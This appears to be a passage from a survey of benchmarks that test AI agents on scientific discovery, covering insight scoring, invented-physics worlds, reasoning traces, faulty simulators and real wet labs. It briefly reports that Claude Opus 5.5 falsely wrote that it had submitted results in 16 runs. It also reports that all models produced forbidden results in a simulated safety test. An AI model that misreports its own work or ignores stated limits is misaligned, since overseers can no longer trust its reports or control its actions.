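- Scientific insights are yes-or-no questions about what the mechanism can explain. There are 306 in total. A problem about Antarctic ice shelves has nine, including why ice deforms differently under compression and extension.

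If the mechanism passes every constraint, its total is

total = (sum of prediction scores + insights credited) / (prediction tests + insight questions)

Suppose a problem has two prediction tests and nine insight questions. An agent that scores 0.9 and 0.8 on the predictions and gets credit for three insights earns (0.9 + 0.8 + 3) / 11, or about 43%. If it breaks a single constraint, its total is zero. Because insights account for nine of the 11 points, perfect predictions with no insights would earn only 18%, whereas an agent could win the Research Entrance Exam just by scoring better on the hidden test cases.

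The table shows average scores in per cent. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, decided on the constraints and the insights.

| | Prediction | Insights | Problems with a failed constraint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 48.8 | 69.7 | 0 of 26 | 63.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4 | 42.4 | 15 of 26 | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9 | 36.2 | 15 of 26 | 27.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4 | 29.4 | 10 of 26 | 28.7 |
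| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.7 | 26.9 | 16 of 26 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9 | 25.9 | 17 of 26 | 19.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 28.8 | 25.2 | 16 of 26 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.9 | 24.4 | 15 of 26 | 14.6 |

The best agents nearly matched the human reference on prediction but fell far short of it on insights. No agent's average predictive accuracy surpassed the human reference, although the abstract describes agents as surpassing human scientists on this measure.

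Fable and Astra predicted equally well, but Fable scored 13 points higher on insights. Their total scores are almost the same because Astra broke constraints on fewer problems. In astrophysics, five agents had prediction scores between 67.1% and 69.8%, but their insight scores ranged from 33.6% to 63.4%.

Geng and colleagues also compared every pair of agents on each problem. Excluding ties, the agent with the better predictions had the worse insight score in 39.9% of these comparisons. If the two scores were unrelated, the figure would be about half, so accurate prediction is only a weak sign of a useful mechanism.

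### Telling the agent what to look for

An agent may miss an insight because it can't find it or because it didn't look for it. To test this, Geng and colleagues gave Fable extra guidance on two problems, about the worm's neural activity and the fusion reactor. General advice that a good mechanism should also open up new research raised the insight part of the total score by 10.0 points on the worm problem and 7.9 on the reactor problem. Showing Fable the insight questions raised it by 32.5 and 15.8 points.

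Fable could therefore answer many of the questions once it had them. A scientist facing a new phenomenon has no list of questions, and writing a good one is part of the research. The test covers only one model and two problems, so the size of the effect for other models and problems is unknown.

Specialists who read Fable's and Astra's logs on neuroscience and plasma problems described four kinds of failure:

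- The agent built its explanation on a choice it hadn't justified. On a problem about how worms navigate, it chose which neurons to record without checking that they represented the behaviour.
- It treated a good fit as a mechanism. On a problem about foraging, it adjusted the strength of connections until the output matched the target, then presented the result as the explanation.
- It noticed an uncertainty and didn't test it. Fable suspected that one reactor result came from a numerical limit in the simulator, but never changed the limit to find out.
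- It stopped at an interesting observation. Astra saw how the plasma responded to changes in temperature and density, but didn't explore whether a different type of turbulence could improve the reactor.

The task descriptions may have caused some of these problems. Astra reported that neither the navigation task nor the simulator's documentation specified which neurons made up the signals it had to predict. It requested clarification and submitted a report that proposed no mechanism, while Fable chose the neurons itself. Unclear targets could partly explain why both kinds of score were low in neuroscience, which supplies ten of the 26 problems.

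The agents also did some things well. For example, Astra tested whether extra inhibition weakened a neuron's response only by lowering its voltage. It added excitation to restore the voltage, but the rhythmic response was still 36 times smaller, so the lower voltage could not be the whole explanation.

### How fair is the comparison with scientists?

The human reference score of 69.7% reflects the current state of research on each problem, not the results of scientists working with the simulator for four hours, as the agents did. That research took months or years of work, often by several people who could read earlier papers, argue with colleagues and start again.

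The questions also favour the human reference because Geng and colleagues drew many of them from the research behind it. A mechanism from a published study should be useful for answering questions about that study's findings. Other questions came from open problems and the specialists' ideas, which may be why the human score is well below 100%. An agent that took a different approach and discovered something valuable would get no credit for it unless it also answered a listed question.

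Geng and colleagues blocked access to the source papers during the runs, but the models may have seen some of the earlier papers in training, which could also have helped the agents. The AI judges may also have been too generous. The fusion specialist considered Fable's reactor submission the best of those reviewed, but closer to a master's student's work than a researcher's.

Judges also helped derive the insights. In the main evaluation, they could run the simulator to see whether an insight followed from the agent's mechanism. In a second evaluation, they had no simulator and credited only insights that the agent had stated and deliberately tested. Fable scored 42.4% in the main evaluation and 22.7% in the second. The second set of instructions was also stricter in other ways, such as crediting each underlying explanation only once, so the difference doesn't measure the judges' contribution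 exactly.

The 27-point gap between Fable and the human reference therefore can't measure how much better a scientist would do under the same conditions. Measuring that would require scientists new to each problem to use the same simulator and time limit. The differences between the seven agents are easier to interpret because they all had the same budget and questions.

### DiscoverPhysics: laws that no textbook contains

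*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann et al., May 2026) removes the link to existing research by using invented physics. The agent explores a two-dimensional world of moving particles, where the forces differ from those in the real world. In some of the 22 worlds, the force weakens unusually fast with distance or reverses direction over time. In others, invisible particles pull on the visible ones. The team published 11 worlds and keeps the other 11 private, so that developers can't train models on them.

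In each of up to 16 rounds, the agent places test particles, sets their speeds and chooses when to measure them. The simulator returns noisy positions. The agent can also propose a law and have a program fit its constants to the data. At the end, it submits a short explanation of the law and a program that implements it.

The evaluation software runs the submitted law on new particles and compares the predicted positions with the true ones. The error is the mean squared distance between them, divided by the natural spread of the trajectories so that worlds with large and small movements are comparable. Claude Opus 4.6 marks the explanation from 0 to 1 against a rubric that physicists wrote. In the world with the fast-fading force, an agent gets full marks for identifying the exponential decay and its approximate range, and 0.4 to 0.6 for describing only a generic attraction. To pass a world,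 an agent needs an error below 0.1 and an explanation score of at least 0.9.

Eleven models each made five attempts at each of 22 worlds. Claude Opus 4.7 passed about 29 of its 110 attempts and GPT-5.5 about 24. Opus solved 11 worlds at least once, GPT-5.5 solved 8, and no other model solved more than two. GPT-5.5 predicted more accurately, with a typical error of 0.002 compared with 0.01 for Opus, but its average explanation score was 0.59, compared with 0.61 for Opus. Wiemann's team takes this as evidence that better prediction does not always come with better understanding, but the two explanation scores are well within each other's margin of error.

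The individual runs are better evidence. In the world with ten invisible masses, neither Opus nor GPT-5.5 ever proposed that the masses existed. Opus gave the visible particles a stronger pull in its model, which matched the motion of distant particles. In one run, it measured an acceleration close to the masses that was 6.7 times larger than its model predicted, and attributed the difference to noise and chaotic motion.

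The opposite failure also occurred in a world with an inverse-square force, where four of GPT-5.5's five runs found the correct law but failed a test in which a particle passes straight through the centre. The force grows without limit as the distance approaches zero, so the predicted path depends on how the program handles very short distances. A physicist who understood the law could make the same programming mistake.

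Another case suggests that the rubric can undervalue a correct answer. In a world called "fractional", Qwen3.5 submitted an inverse-square force with a strength of about 0.16. Its prediction error was only 0.0005, but its explanation scored 0.5 because it didn't identify the fractional Laplacian, the mathematical operator that generates the force. In two dimensions, one such operator, the square root of the ordinary Laplacian, produces exactly an inverse-square force of strength 1/(2π), or about 0.159. The team's failure analysis uses the same constant for this world, so Qwen3.5 had probably found the right force.

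### Chosen and supplied experiments

Wiemann's team also ran a version in which a program placed the test particles at random, while the agent still analysed the results and proposed laws. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better when they chose the experiments themselves. The open models did about equally well either way, which could mean they chose poor experiments or couldn't use good ones.

The number of rounds affected the two leading models differently. GPT-5.5 gave better explanations than Opus with two, four or eight rounds, but its explanations stopped improving significantly after four. Its prediction error kept falling, as if it had settled on a law and was adjusting the constants. Opus's explanations kept improving through 16 rounds.

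Two Opus runs in the same world show how much the choice of experiment can matter. The force in that world alternates between attraction and repulsion over a cycle of four time units. In one run, Opus noticed that the particles' speeds oscillated, measured them for longer and found the cycle. In the other, it saw what looked like a steady attraction and switched to shorter and shorter measurements. The force changes by only about 11% during the first 0.3 time units, so a law with a constant force fits those data well. Opus submitted such a law after five rounds, with 11 still available.

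In *SciGame*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison using scientific laws from the literature and altered versions of them. The agent either received four observations or chose its own experiments. On altered versions of recently published laws, GPT-6 Astra found the exact law in 9.7% of runs with supplied data and 16.7% with its own experiments. For the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, the rate fell from 8.3% to 1.4%. Each condition had 72 runs, so these rates represent only 1 to 12 successes. Terra's fall on the original laws, from 20.8% to 6.9%, is stronger evidence that choosing experiments can hurt a weaker agent. However, an agent that chose its own experiments also decided when to stop, so it may have done worse because it stopped too early rather than because it chose poor experiments.

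Zhao and colleagues scored explanations separately from predictions and found many good explanations paired with wrong formulas. If the true law is y = x³ and an agent proposes y = x², the agent can correctly explain that y rises ever faster with x, but at x = 10 it predicts 100 instead of 1,000. A rubric that mainly checks the direction of each effect would miss this error, so an explanation score can't replace a prediction test either.

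### LongChang: discovery without a task

The agents in EurekaBench and DiscoverPhysics are told that there is something to discover. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced LongChang, a test in which the agent is not told this. The agent enters a simulated room with balls and boxes, and the prompt tells it to explore freely and report what it learns. It can push, throw and hold objects, and build devices such as a pendulum or a weighing platform.

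In 14 of the 15 rooms, one physical law is different. For example, heavier objects may fall more slowly, or red balls may attract each other. The remaining room follows ordinary physics. An agent has up to 100 turns. To count as a discovery, its report must correctly describe the altered law, including when it applies, and its experiments must support every claim. GPT-6.1 Sol judges whether the report meets both requirements.

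Yang and colleagues ran 12 models three times in each room. GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 7 of its 42 runs in altered rooms (16.7%), and the other 11 models made none. Astra's experiments supported its claims in 41 of 42 reports, but it usually found only part of the law. In one report, it established that the red balls it had tested attract each other, but not how the force depends on distance or whether it applies to other red balls.

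Claude Opus 5 also described the altered law correctly in seven runs, almost as many as Astra's eight, but none of Opus 5's reports passed the check on evidence. Opus 5 used an average of 86 turns, compared with Astra's 39. A longer investigation may lead to more claims, and a single unsupported claim fails the whole report. The contrast between one successful model and 11 unsuccessful ones therefore depends partly on this rule.

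One room shows why an unexpected observation matters when there is no task. A constant force pushes the red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object switches the force off for ten time units. Astra was holding the blue ball when the red one started moving by itself. Astra postponed its planned collision, timed the delay, and tested whether pushing the blue ball also restarted the timer. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar movement but continued with its original plan.

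Astra made discoveries in 12 of 42 runs when it was told to look for altered laws and given a clue about the room, up from 7 without this help. When it couldn't build devices, it made two. Both differences are in the expected direction, but with so few runs they could be due to chance. A limit of 500 turns made no difference, because Astra still stopped after about 40.

The ordinary room tests for the opposite mistake, finding a new law where there isn't one. The judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports from this room for false or unsupported claims. In one, DeepSeek Flash pushed a ball equally hard on different parts of the floor, saw it travel further on a grey tile and concluded that the tile had less friction. The ball was already moving before each push, so a difference in its starting speed could have produced the same result.

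## How agents choose experiments and treat evidence

A score for the final answer can't show whether an agent learned from its experiments, so some evaluations also examine the investigation.

### Turning an agent's record into a graph

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) introduced Corral, a set of interactive environments in eight domains. In one, the agent identifies the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents, measuring acidity and doing flame tests, and each test uses up some of the solution. In another, it works out a hidden network of resistors by measuring the resistance between pairs of points. Other domains mostly require the agent to carry out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation.

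The team ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS more than 25,000 times in total, each with two scaffolds. A scaffold is the software around a language model that formats its prompts, runs the tools it calls and returns the results. In the ReAct scaffold, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls in one stream of text, while in the other it calls tools through a structured interface.

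A trace is a record of everything the agent wrote and every result it received during a run. Ríos-García and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn 626 traces into graphs. The model labelled each step, for example as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a judgement about the evidence, then drew arrows between related steps, such as from a hypothesis to its test or from an old hypothesis to its replacement. A program searched the graphs for patterns, such as unused evidence, meaning evidence with no arrow to a later step.

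In one trace, Sonnet 4.5 was identifying a molecule from its spectra and suspected an isopropyl ester. It simulated that ester's spectrum and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed three. It wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but then blamed the simulation for the mismatch and submitted the ester as its answer. The graph has an arrow marking the contradiction but none leading to a revised hypothesis.

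These are the percentages of traces that contained each pattern:

| Pattern | All | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence never used | 68 | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| A hypothesis never tested | 53 | 48 | 44 | 72 |
| No hypothesis ever revised | 71 | 57 | 78 | 82 |
| A hypothesis revised after contrary evidence | 26 | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7 | 13 | 2 | 6 |

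Sonnet 4.5 was the most successful of the three models in most environments, but it also had the most traces with unused evidence. This is partly because one unused result is enough for a trace to count, and Sonnet 4.5 tended to make the most tool calls. If each result had a 5% chance of going unused, a trace with 10 results would count 40% of the time, and a trace with 30 results would count 79% of the time. The 68% figure therefore doesn't mean that agents ignored most of their evidence.

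The labelling rules probably raise the figure further. Every reply from a tool counts as evidence, apparently including confirmations that a file was saved. These confirmations may explain why the rate was higher for procedural tasks (82%) than for tasks that require hypotheses (60%). The labelling model was also given only 20 messages at a time, so it couldn't link a result to a judgement 25 messages later.

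Three experts agreed with 95.7% of the model's labels on 25 traces. They checked only labels the model had already produced, so their review doesn't measure how many arrows it missed. Ríos-García and colleagues give much lower rates of revision after contrary evidence in the text of their appendix than in its table, 4% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o. The table above uses the rates from the appendix's table because they agree with the paper's headline figures.

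An agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise, so a low revision rate isn't always a fault. Unresolved contradictions, like the one about the ester, are clearer failures. They appeared in 23% of Sonnet 4.5's traces, 24% of GPT-4o's and 8% of GPT-OSS's.

People can also label agents' steps, as in *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents*, which covers 10,926 steps from agents looking for hidden equations. The paper counts an experiment as strategic if it changes only one variable. Changing one variable at a time makes its effect easy to see but can miss interactions between variables, so a well-chosen experiment that changes several may not count as strategic.

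### How well static questions predicted success in Corral

Ríos-García and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice questions for each domain, some on knowledge and some on reasoning. One reasoning question describes a black salt that dissolves in nitric acid to give a green solution, and asks which of four statements about it is correct. The questions are a small static benchmark on the same subjects as the agents' tasks.

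The team estimated each model's ability from its answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing. The probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If its ability is one unit higher, its chance is 73% when a = 1 and 95% when a = 3. Questions with a large a therefore count for more in the estimate of θ.

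A second statistical model used these abilities to predict which agent runs would succeed. Estimated reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation this model explained, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. This result partly supports static tests, since a few dozen questions about a domain helped predict which agents would do well in it.

However, the prediction is based on only three language models, so any other advantage of the best one could be mistaken for reasoning ability. For example, GPT-OSS made formatting errors in 41% of its traces, compared with 0.5% for Sonnet 4.5. The appendix attributes 45.2% of the explained variation to knowledge and reasoning together and labels this share "model identity", a more cautious description.

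The raw scores show how uneven the relationship was. The table compares the percentage of reasoning questions each model answered correctly with its average score as an agent, using structured tool calls on the narrowest version of each task:

| Domain | Sonnet 4.5: questions | Sonnet 4.5: agent | GPT-4o: questions | GPT-4o: agent | GPT-OSS: questions | GPT-OSS: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
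| Resistor networks | 70 | 73 | 40 | 0 | 45 | 47 |
| Ions in solution | 70 | 56 | 30 | 6 | 60 | 16 |
| Molecular simulation | 95 | 80 | 95 | 13 | 95 | 60 |
| Catalyst surfaces | 90 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 86 | 100 |

All three models answered 19 of the 20 questions on molecular simulation correctly, but their scores as agents ranged from 13% to 80%. The questions were too easy to separate the models and didn't test whether a model could get a long simulation to run.

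The scaffold's 1.5% figure is also easy to misread, because the statistical model has a single effect for each scaffold across all language models. It therefore can't represent a scaffold that works badly with only one of them. On catalyst surfaces, for example, GPT-OSS scored 0% with ReAct and 100% with structured tool calls, while Sonnet 4.5 scored 100% with both.

Ríos-García and colleagues then tested whether a good start would improve an agent's work. They replayed steps from an earlier successful run and let the agent continue from there. One or two steps were enough to help agents predict the properties of materials. Agents identifying molecules and ions improved only when they received nearly the whole run, which already contained most of the evidence they needed.

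GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other two models from 2025, so the rates in these traces may not hold for current models. In a November 2026 evaluation, Sonnet 4.5 did much worse than newer models.

### SciResearch-Eval: measuring with a faulty simulator

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, tests agents on measuring the thermal properties of a plate of unknown material. A heater warms the front of the plate, and air cools the back. The agent must find the plate's conductivity (how easily heat flows through it), its heat capacity (how much heat it stores) and how quickly its back loses heat to the air. The agent starts with the temperature readings from one experiment and may design four more, choosing the heater's power, the duration and the positions of the thermometers. It also has a simulator, and software that finds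 the property values that make the simulator best match the readings.

In some tasks the simulator leaves out real physics. The plate may have a glued joint that slows the heat, conduct heat better when it is hot, radiate heat from its front or lose heat through its sides. The fit can still look excellent. In one example with a hidden joint, the simulated temperatures almost matched the readings, but the fitted conductivity was 12% too low. The small remaining errors followed a pattern instead of scattering like noise, which was a sign that the simulator was missing some physics.

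The "real" plate is a more detailed simulation, so Weston and colleagues know the true values exactly. In about 30% of the tasks, nothing is wrong with the simulator, which guards against agents that distrust every simulator.

### Scoring an agent's uncertainty

The agent reports each property as a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value. If its confidence is justified, about 95% of its ranges will do so. The actual share is called coverage. An agent could reach high coverage with absurdly wide ranges, so Weston and colleagues also use an interval score, for which lower is better:

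interval score = width of the range + 40 × distance by which the range misses the truth

They measure both lengths on a logarithmic scale, so that an error by a factor of two counts equally for large and small values. For a true conductivity of 0.70, they give these examples:

| Reported range | Contains the truth? | Interval score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 to 0.72 | yes | 0.025 |
| 0.35 to 1.40 | yes | 0.60 |
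| 0.80 to 1.75 | no | 2.66 |
| 1.15 to 1.25 | no | 8.66 |

In the third row, the width is log₁₀(1.75/0.80) ≈ 0.34 and the miss is log₁₀(0.80/0.70) ≈ 0.058. The score is therefore 0.34 + 40 × 0.058 ≈ 2.66.

Because of the factor of 40, an agent gets its lowest expected score by reporting the range it actually believes has a 95% chance of containing the truth, with equal chances of a miss on either side. Raising the upper end by a small amount d always adds d to the score, but also subtracts 40d if the truth lies above the range. Raising it therefore helps only if the agent thinks the truth has more than a 1 in 40 chance, or 2.5%, of lying above the range. The same reasoning applies to lowering the lower end, so the best range leaves out 2.5% on each side.

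Nine models each tried 93 tasks three times. Most of them coped well when the physics was right but the data were weak, or when they could choose the correct simulator from a list. The table covers the 38 tasks in which the simulator lacked real physics and the agent had no correct alternative. Apart from the interval score, the figures are percentages:

| Model, default settings | Coverage | Interval score | Named the missing physics | Ran a gentle experiment | Used one dataset for its answer |
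|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 | 0.020 | 89 | 50 | 94 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 0.037 | 66 | 70 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 0.77 | 35 | 8 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56 | 0.75 | 25 | 42 | 56 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49 | 1.35 | 14 | 7 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39 | 1.39 | 3 | 17 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 1.43 | 14 | 31 | 28 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22 | 2.07 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 20 | 1.76 | 0 | 28 | 1 |

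Astra and Fable 5.2 achieved high coverage without relying on wide ranges. Astra's typical error was about 0.2%, compared with 17% for Opus 5.5, and its ranges were usually narrower.

### Experiments in which the faulty simulator still works

One practice task shows how Astra did this. The agent had to report a plate's conductivity at room temperature. The plate conducted better when hot, but the simulator treated its conductivity as constant. Opus 5.5 heated the plate strongly in all its experiments, so the simulator returned the conductivity of a hot plate. Opus reported a range of 0.80 to 1.75, which missed the true value of 0.70. Astra added experiments with gentle heating, which kept the plate close to room temperature, so the simulator's error hardly mattered. It reported a range of 0.68 to 0.72. Opus could have estimated the true value from its own data, because a straight line through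 its two fits gives 0.71 at zero heating.

Other kinds of missing physics call for other experiments. If the simulator leaves out heat loss through the sides, a short run helps because it ends before much heat escapes. If it leaves out a glued joint, thermometers inside the plate can locate the joint and measure the conductivity on either side. Astra and Fable 5.2 also checked where the simulator worked. They nearly always based their answer on a single dataset, usually one the simulator fitted almost as closely as the noise allowed. Opus often combined datasets that the simulator couldn't explain, with typical errors 21 times the noise.

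Sonnet 5.5 ran a gentle experiment in 48 of its 114 attempts, but in 37 of those 48 it failed to use the experiment properly and based its answer on data that the simulator didn't fit.

Naming the missing physics didn't guarantee accurate ranges either. When Opus named it correctly, its ranges contained the truth 77% of the time. Astra's ranges contained the truth 100% of the time when it named the cause and 82% when it didn't. Astra identified heat loss through the sides in only one of 33 attempts, but its ranges on those tasks still contained the truth 85% of the time. Grading only the explanations would have missed much of what Astra did well.

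The agents' predictions did not reveal the problem either. Each agent also had to predict the outcome of an experiment with three times the permitted power and duration. Astra and the newer Claude models always gave a range that contained the true outcome, even though the Claude 5.5 models often had the plate's properties wrong.

### Hints and longer reasoning

Weston and colleagues tested whether advice would improve the three Claude 5.5 models. Telling them to widen their ranges to allow for a faulty simulator changed nothing. Describing Astra's strategy more than halved the typical error for Opus and Sonnet, and improved all three models' interval scores by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5. But overall coverage rose by seven percentage points at most, because the models also narrowed their ranges. The advice nearly solved the tasks in which conductivity changed with temperature, where Opus's coverage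 rose from 73% to 98%. It didn't help with heat loss through the sides, where Opus's coverage went from 35% to 32%. The advice to heat gently is easy to follow, but to deal with heat loss through the sides, the agent has to work out when the heat will reach them.

Letting the models reason for longer made a much bigger difference. At its second-highest reasoning setting, Opus 5.5 reached 97% coverage, but it wrote about 47,000 tokens (word fragments) per attempt instead of 3,500. Unlike Astra, it improved mainly by identifying which of its datasets to trust, and only 32% of its attempts included a gentle experiment. But longer reasoning didn't guarantee success. Qwen3.8-27B wrote about 70,000 tokens by default and had only 38% coverage.

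At default settings, Fable 5.2 wrote about 21,000 tokens and Astra 3,300. When Fable was limited to a length similar to Astra's, its coverage fell to 80%. The default ranking therefore partly reflects how much each model reasons at those settings.

The evaluation covers a single physical problem, and no people have tried the tasks under the same conditions. Astra always used all four of the extra experiments allowed, while Opus 5.5 ran about two on average, so a larger budget could widen the gap between them.

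### Fabricated results

The readings in SciResearch-Eval are noisy but genuine, whereas *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) tests what agents do when a result is false. Cui turned 30 neuroscience papers into trees of topics, studies and results. The agent proposes a line of research and then a study, and the software matches each proposal to the closest topic or study in the paper. It then returns the paper's result or, with a probability that the tester sets, a plausible false result that contradicts the paper. The agent can repeat the study, move to a new subtopic or draw a conclusion. Cui counts a false result as detected if the agent immediately asks to repeat the study.

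The models, which included o3, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, generally repeated more studies as false results became more common. But the share of false results they detected could fall below 50%. Many of the models had recognised about half of the false results when Cui showed them each one separately and asked whether it was valid. Cui concludes that a long investigation weakens an agent's judgement because trying to keep the story coherent makes the agent less likely to doubt results.

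The two tests aren't directly comparable, because the separate test only asked the model whether a statement was valid. During an investigation it has three options, and repeating a study delays its progress. How often an agent repeats studies with true results also matters. An agent that repeats 50% of both true and false results repeats more false ones than an agent that repeats 30% of false results and 2% of true ones, but only the latter can tell them apart. Cui found that agents repeated studies far less often after true results than after false ones, so they had some ability to distinguish them.

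Detection is also defined narrowly, as immediate repetition. A researcher who doubts a result may test the same idea with a different method, and an agent that did so would get no credit.

### Does written reasoning show how an agent decided?

Much of the evidence about how agents reach their answers comes from what they write, which may not match what produced the answer. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested this connection by changing the data. They took 18 questions about gene activity in single cells and made versions of each dataset in which the evidence for the correct answer was intact, was missing, or pointed to a different answer.

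In one run, the agent was asked which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels, after the gene PECAM1 had been deleted from the data. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but answered PECAM1 anyway because it had ruled out the other options, and the benchmark gave it full marks.

Agents running on Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. Zhang and Li also calculated a stricter score, which required an agent to answer correctly from the original data, change its answer or raise a warning when the evidence was missing, and follow the evidence when it was reversed. The Claude agents scored 41%. When the researchers hid the gene names in ten of the tasks, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%, so the agents' prior knowledge of the genes had probably kept some runs from following the data.

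An agent may have a good reason not to follow reversed evidence. If a dataset contradicts decades of research on PECAM1, a labelling error is a likely explanation, and a careful biologist would report the conflict instead of accepting the new answer. An agent that does the same gets no credit under the stricter score. That score also requires success in three separate runs, so ordinary variation between runs lowers it.

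Zhang and Li argue that a single trace can never prove that an answer came from the data. Two agents could write the same trace and give the same answer, even if only one of them would have answered differently had the data been different. They are right, but a trace can still be useful evidence. The agent that reported PECAM1 missing had plainly seen the change, even though it didn't act on it.

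An agent's statements about its own actions are easier to check. In SciResearch-Eval, Opus 5.5 reached its input limit and then failed to submit an answer in 33 runs at the highest reasoning setting. In 16 of those runs, it wrote that it had submitted its results. Similarly, the models that Akke and colleagues tested on optimisation often wrote that they intended to explore, but this didn't predict how new their experiments were.

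Conversely, an agent may use a result without mentioning it. Corral's graphs would then show the result as unused even if it had changed the agent's next step. The problem is likely to be worse for models that write little between tool calls.

One response is to make the agent keep a more formal record. The protocol in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) ties every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence and records each hypothesis from proposal to verdict. In its experiments, an agent that only planned its work didn't explicitly revise its beliefs unless asked. A formal record is easier to audit, but an agent could still reach a conclusion first and choose the evidence afterwards. An evaluator could test for this by altering the cited result, rerunning the agent from that point and checking whether its belief changes.

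## Design choices in interactive environments and their costs

An evaluator can easily change one result in a simulator and rerun an agent from that point. In a real laboratory, this usually means repeating the whole investigation, because the earlier experiments have used up samples and machine time. The checks an evaluator can run therefore depend on decisions the designer made before any agent started, above all the choice of oracle.

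### Looking up, predicting or simulating an outcome

The cheapest way to give an agent real measurements is to look them up in the records of past experiments. *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) does this for five of its six tasks, called campaigns. In the largest, the agent looks for more active versions of a bacterial enzyme that breaks down DNA. It orders four batches of 96 variants from a list of 20,000, and the software returns the activity class that the original laboratory recorded for each. These outcomes reflect everything that affects the real enzyme, including effects nobody knows how to simulate. Agents took between about five and 90 minutes per attempt.

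An agent can't order anything that the original laboratory didn't test, so a good idea outside the recorded data gets no credit. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed sensible genes that were missing from the recorded Cell Painting data. Wen and Liu also don't allow an agent to measure a variant twice, so it can't check whether a surprising result was noise.

A fitted model fills the gaps between recorded experiments. In Wen and Liu's sixth campaign, the agent looks for copper alloys that turn carbon dioxide into propylene. The original researchers tested 300 catalysts and trained a model on the results, and this model now supplies an outcome for any of the 736 alloys the agent can choose. Wen and Liu limited the other metals to 5% of each alloy so that the model would interpolate between measured examples rather than extrapolate beyond them.

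Even small errors matter when an agent searches for the highest value. Suppose 100 recipes all have a true yield of 50%, and the model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest prediction will be around 62 or 63%, and an agent that searches well will find it. If the evaluator scores the agent against the same model, this error counts as a discovery. LEAPBench also uses a fitted oracle and has the same weakness.

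A fitted model can simulate only experiments that match its inputs. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) lets agents design their own experiments in 52 tasks, using more than 100 types of action. No table could cover every request, so a second agent simulates the laboratory. It reads the real laboratory's records, runs calculators built from them and returns a reading. A language model that saw only the task description sometimes returned readings that contradicted the records, or gave a different reading when the same request was repeated. Access to the records almost eliminated both faults. However, a reading for an experiment unlike any on record cannot be checked against a real result.

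A simulator accepts any experiment within its rules, and the designer knows the exact truth, but the simulated world may differ from the real one. In *SlowLab*, Ding and Feng (2026) tested this for a greenhouse simulator by feeding it the control decisions from a real 2019 growing competition, with error limits they had fixed in advance. The simulator passed on carbon dioxide but failed on humidity and on temperature, where the typical error was 2.6 °C against a limit of 2.0 °C. Ding and Feng therefore warn that their figures don't predict what would happen in a real greenhouse.

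### A real laboratory

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that a program can check many mathematical results at almost no cost, whereas each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE), which a company and several universities released in November 2026, gives an idea of how long laboratory experiments take. DeepTech reports that seven language models sent instructions to automated laboratories in Sydney and Singapore. Their 4,079 experiments took 46,626 minutes of machine time, or about 11 minutes each, even though the organisers had chosen cheap and fast chemistry based on colour and acidity. Getting the whole system to work took nine months, according to 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026).

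In one type of task, the model mixes four to eight ingredients to match a target colour. Most optimisation tasks allowed 12 rounds. With four ingredients, 3 of 54 runs in Sydney met the strict standard, as did 15 runs of the corresponding task in Singapore. With eight ingredients, none of 54 runs met it. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 out of 100 for optimisation in simulation but 16.46 in the real laboratories.

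Part of that gap may come from the equipment. If a pipette's error is close to the permitted colour difference, even an excellent agent will often miss the target. The difference between the two cities also suggests that a score depends on both the model and the laboratory. Giving a classical optimiser or a chemist 12 rounds on the same machines would show how many of the failures an agent could have avoided.

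AISLE also tested whether models notice a fault. The organisers introduced a hidden pipetting error partway through some runs, and the model returned to the target in 12 of the 20 affected runs. Claude repeated an old recipe, got a different result and correctly concluded that something had changed. But it kept mixing old and new data in its calculations and recovered only in the last round. Kimi saw the same kind of inconsistency, attributed it to noise and never recovered. Gemini, which had the best score for optimisation in the real laboratories, did not recover in any of its three runs.

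The organisers ran their safety test in simulation, where a mistake can't damage anything. They told the models in advance which results were forbidden, and a run passed only if it reached the target without producing one. No model passed any run. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.53 for simulated optimisation but 24.98 for safety. Scoring only the endpoint would have missed this problem, because a model can produce a forbidden result on its way to an excellent final recipe.

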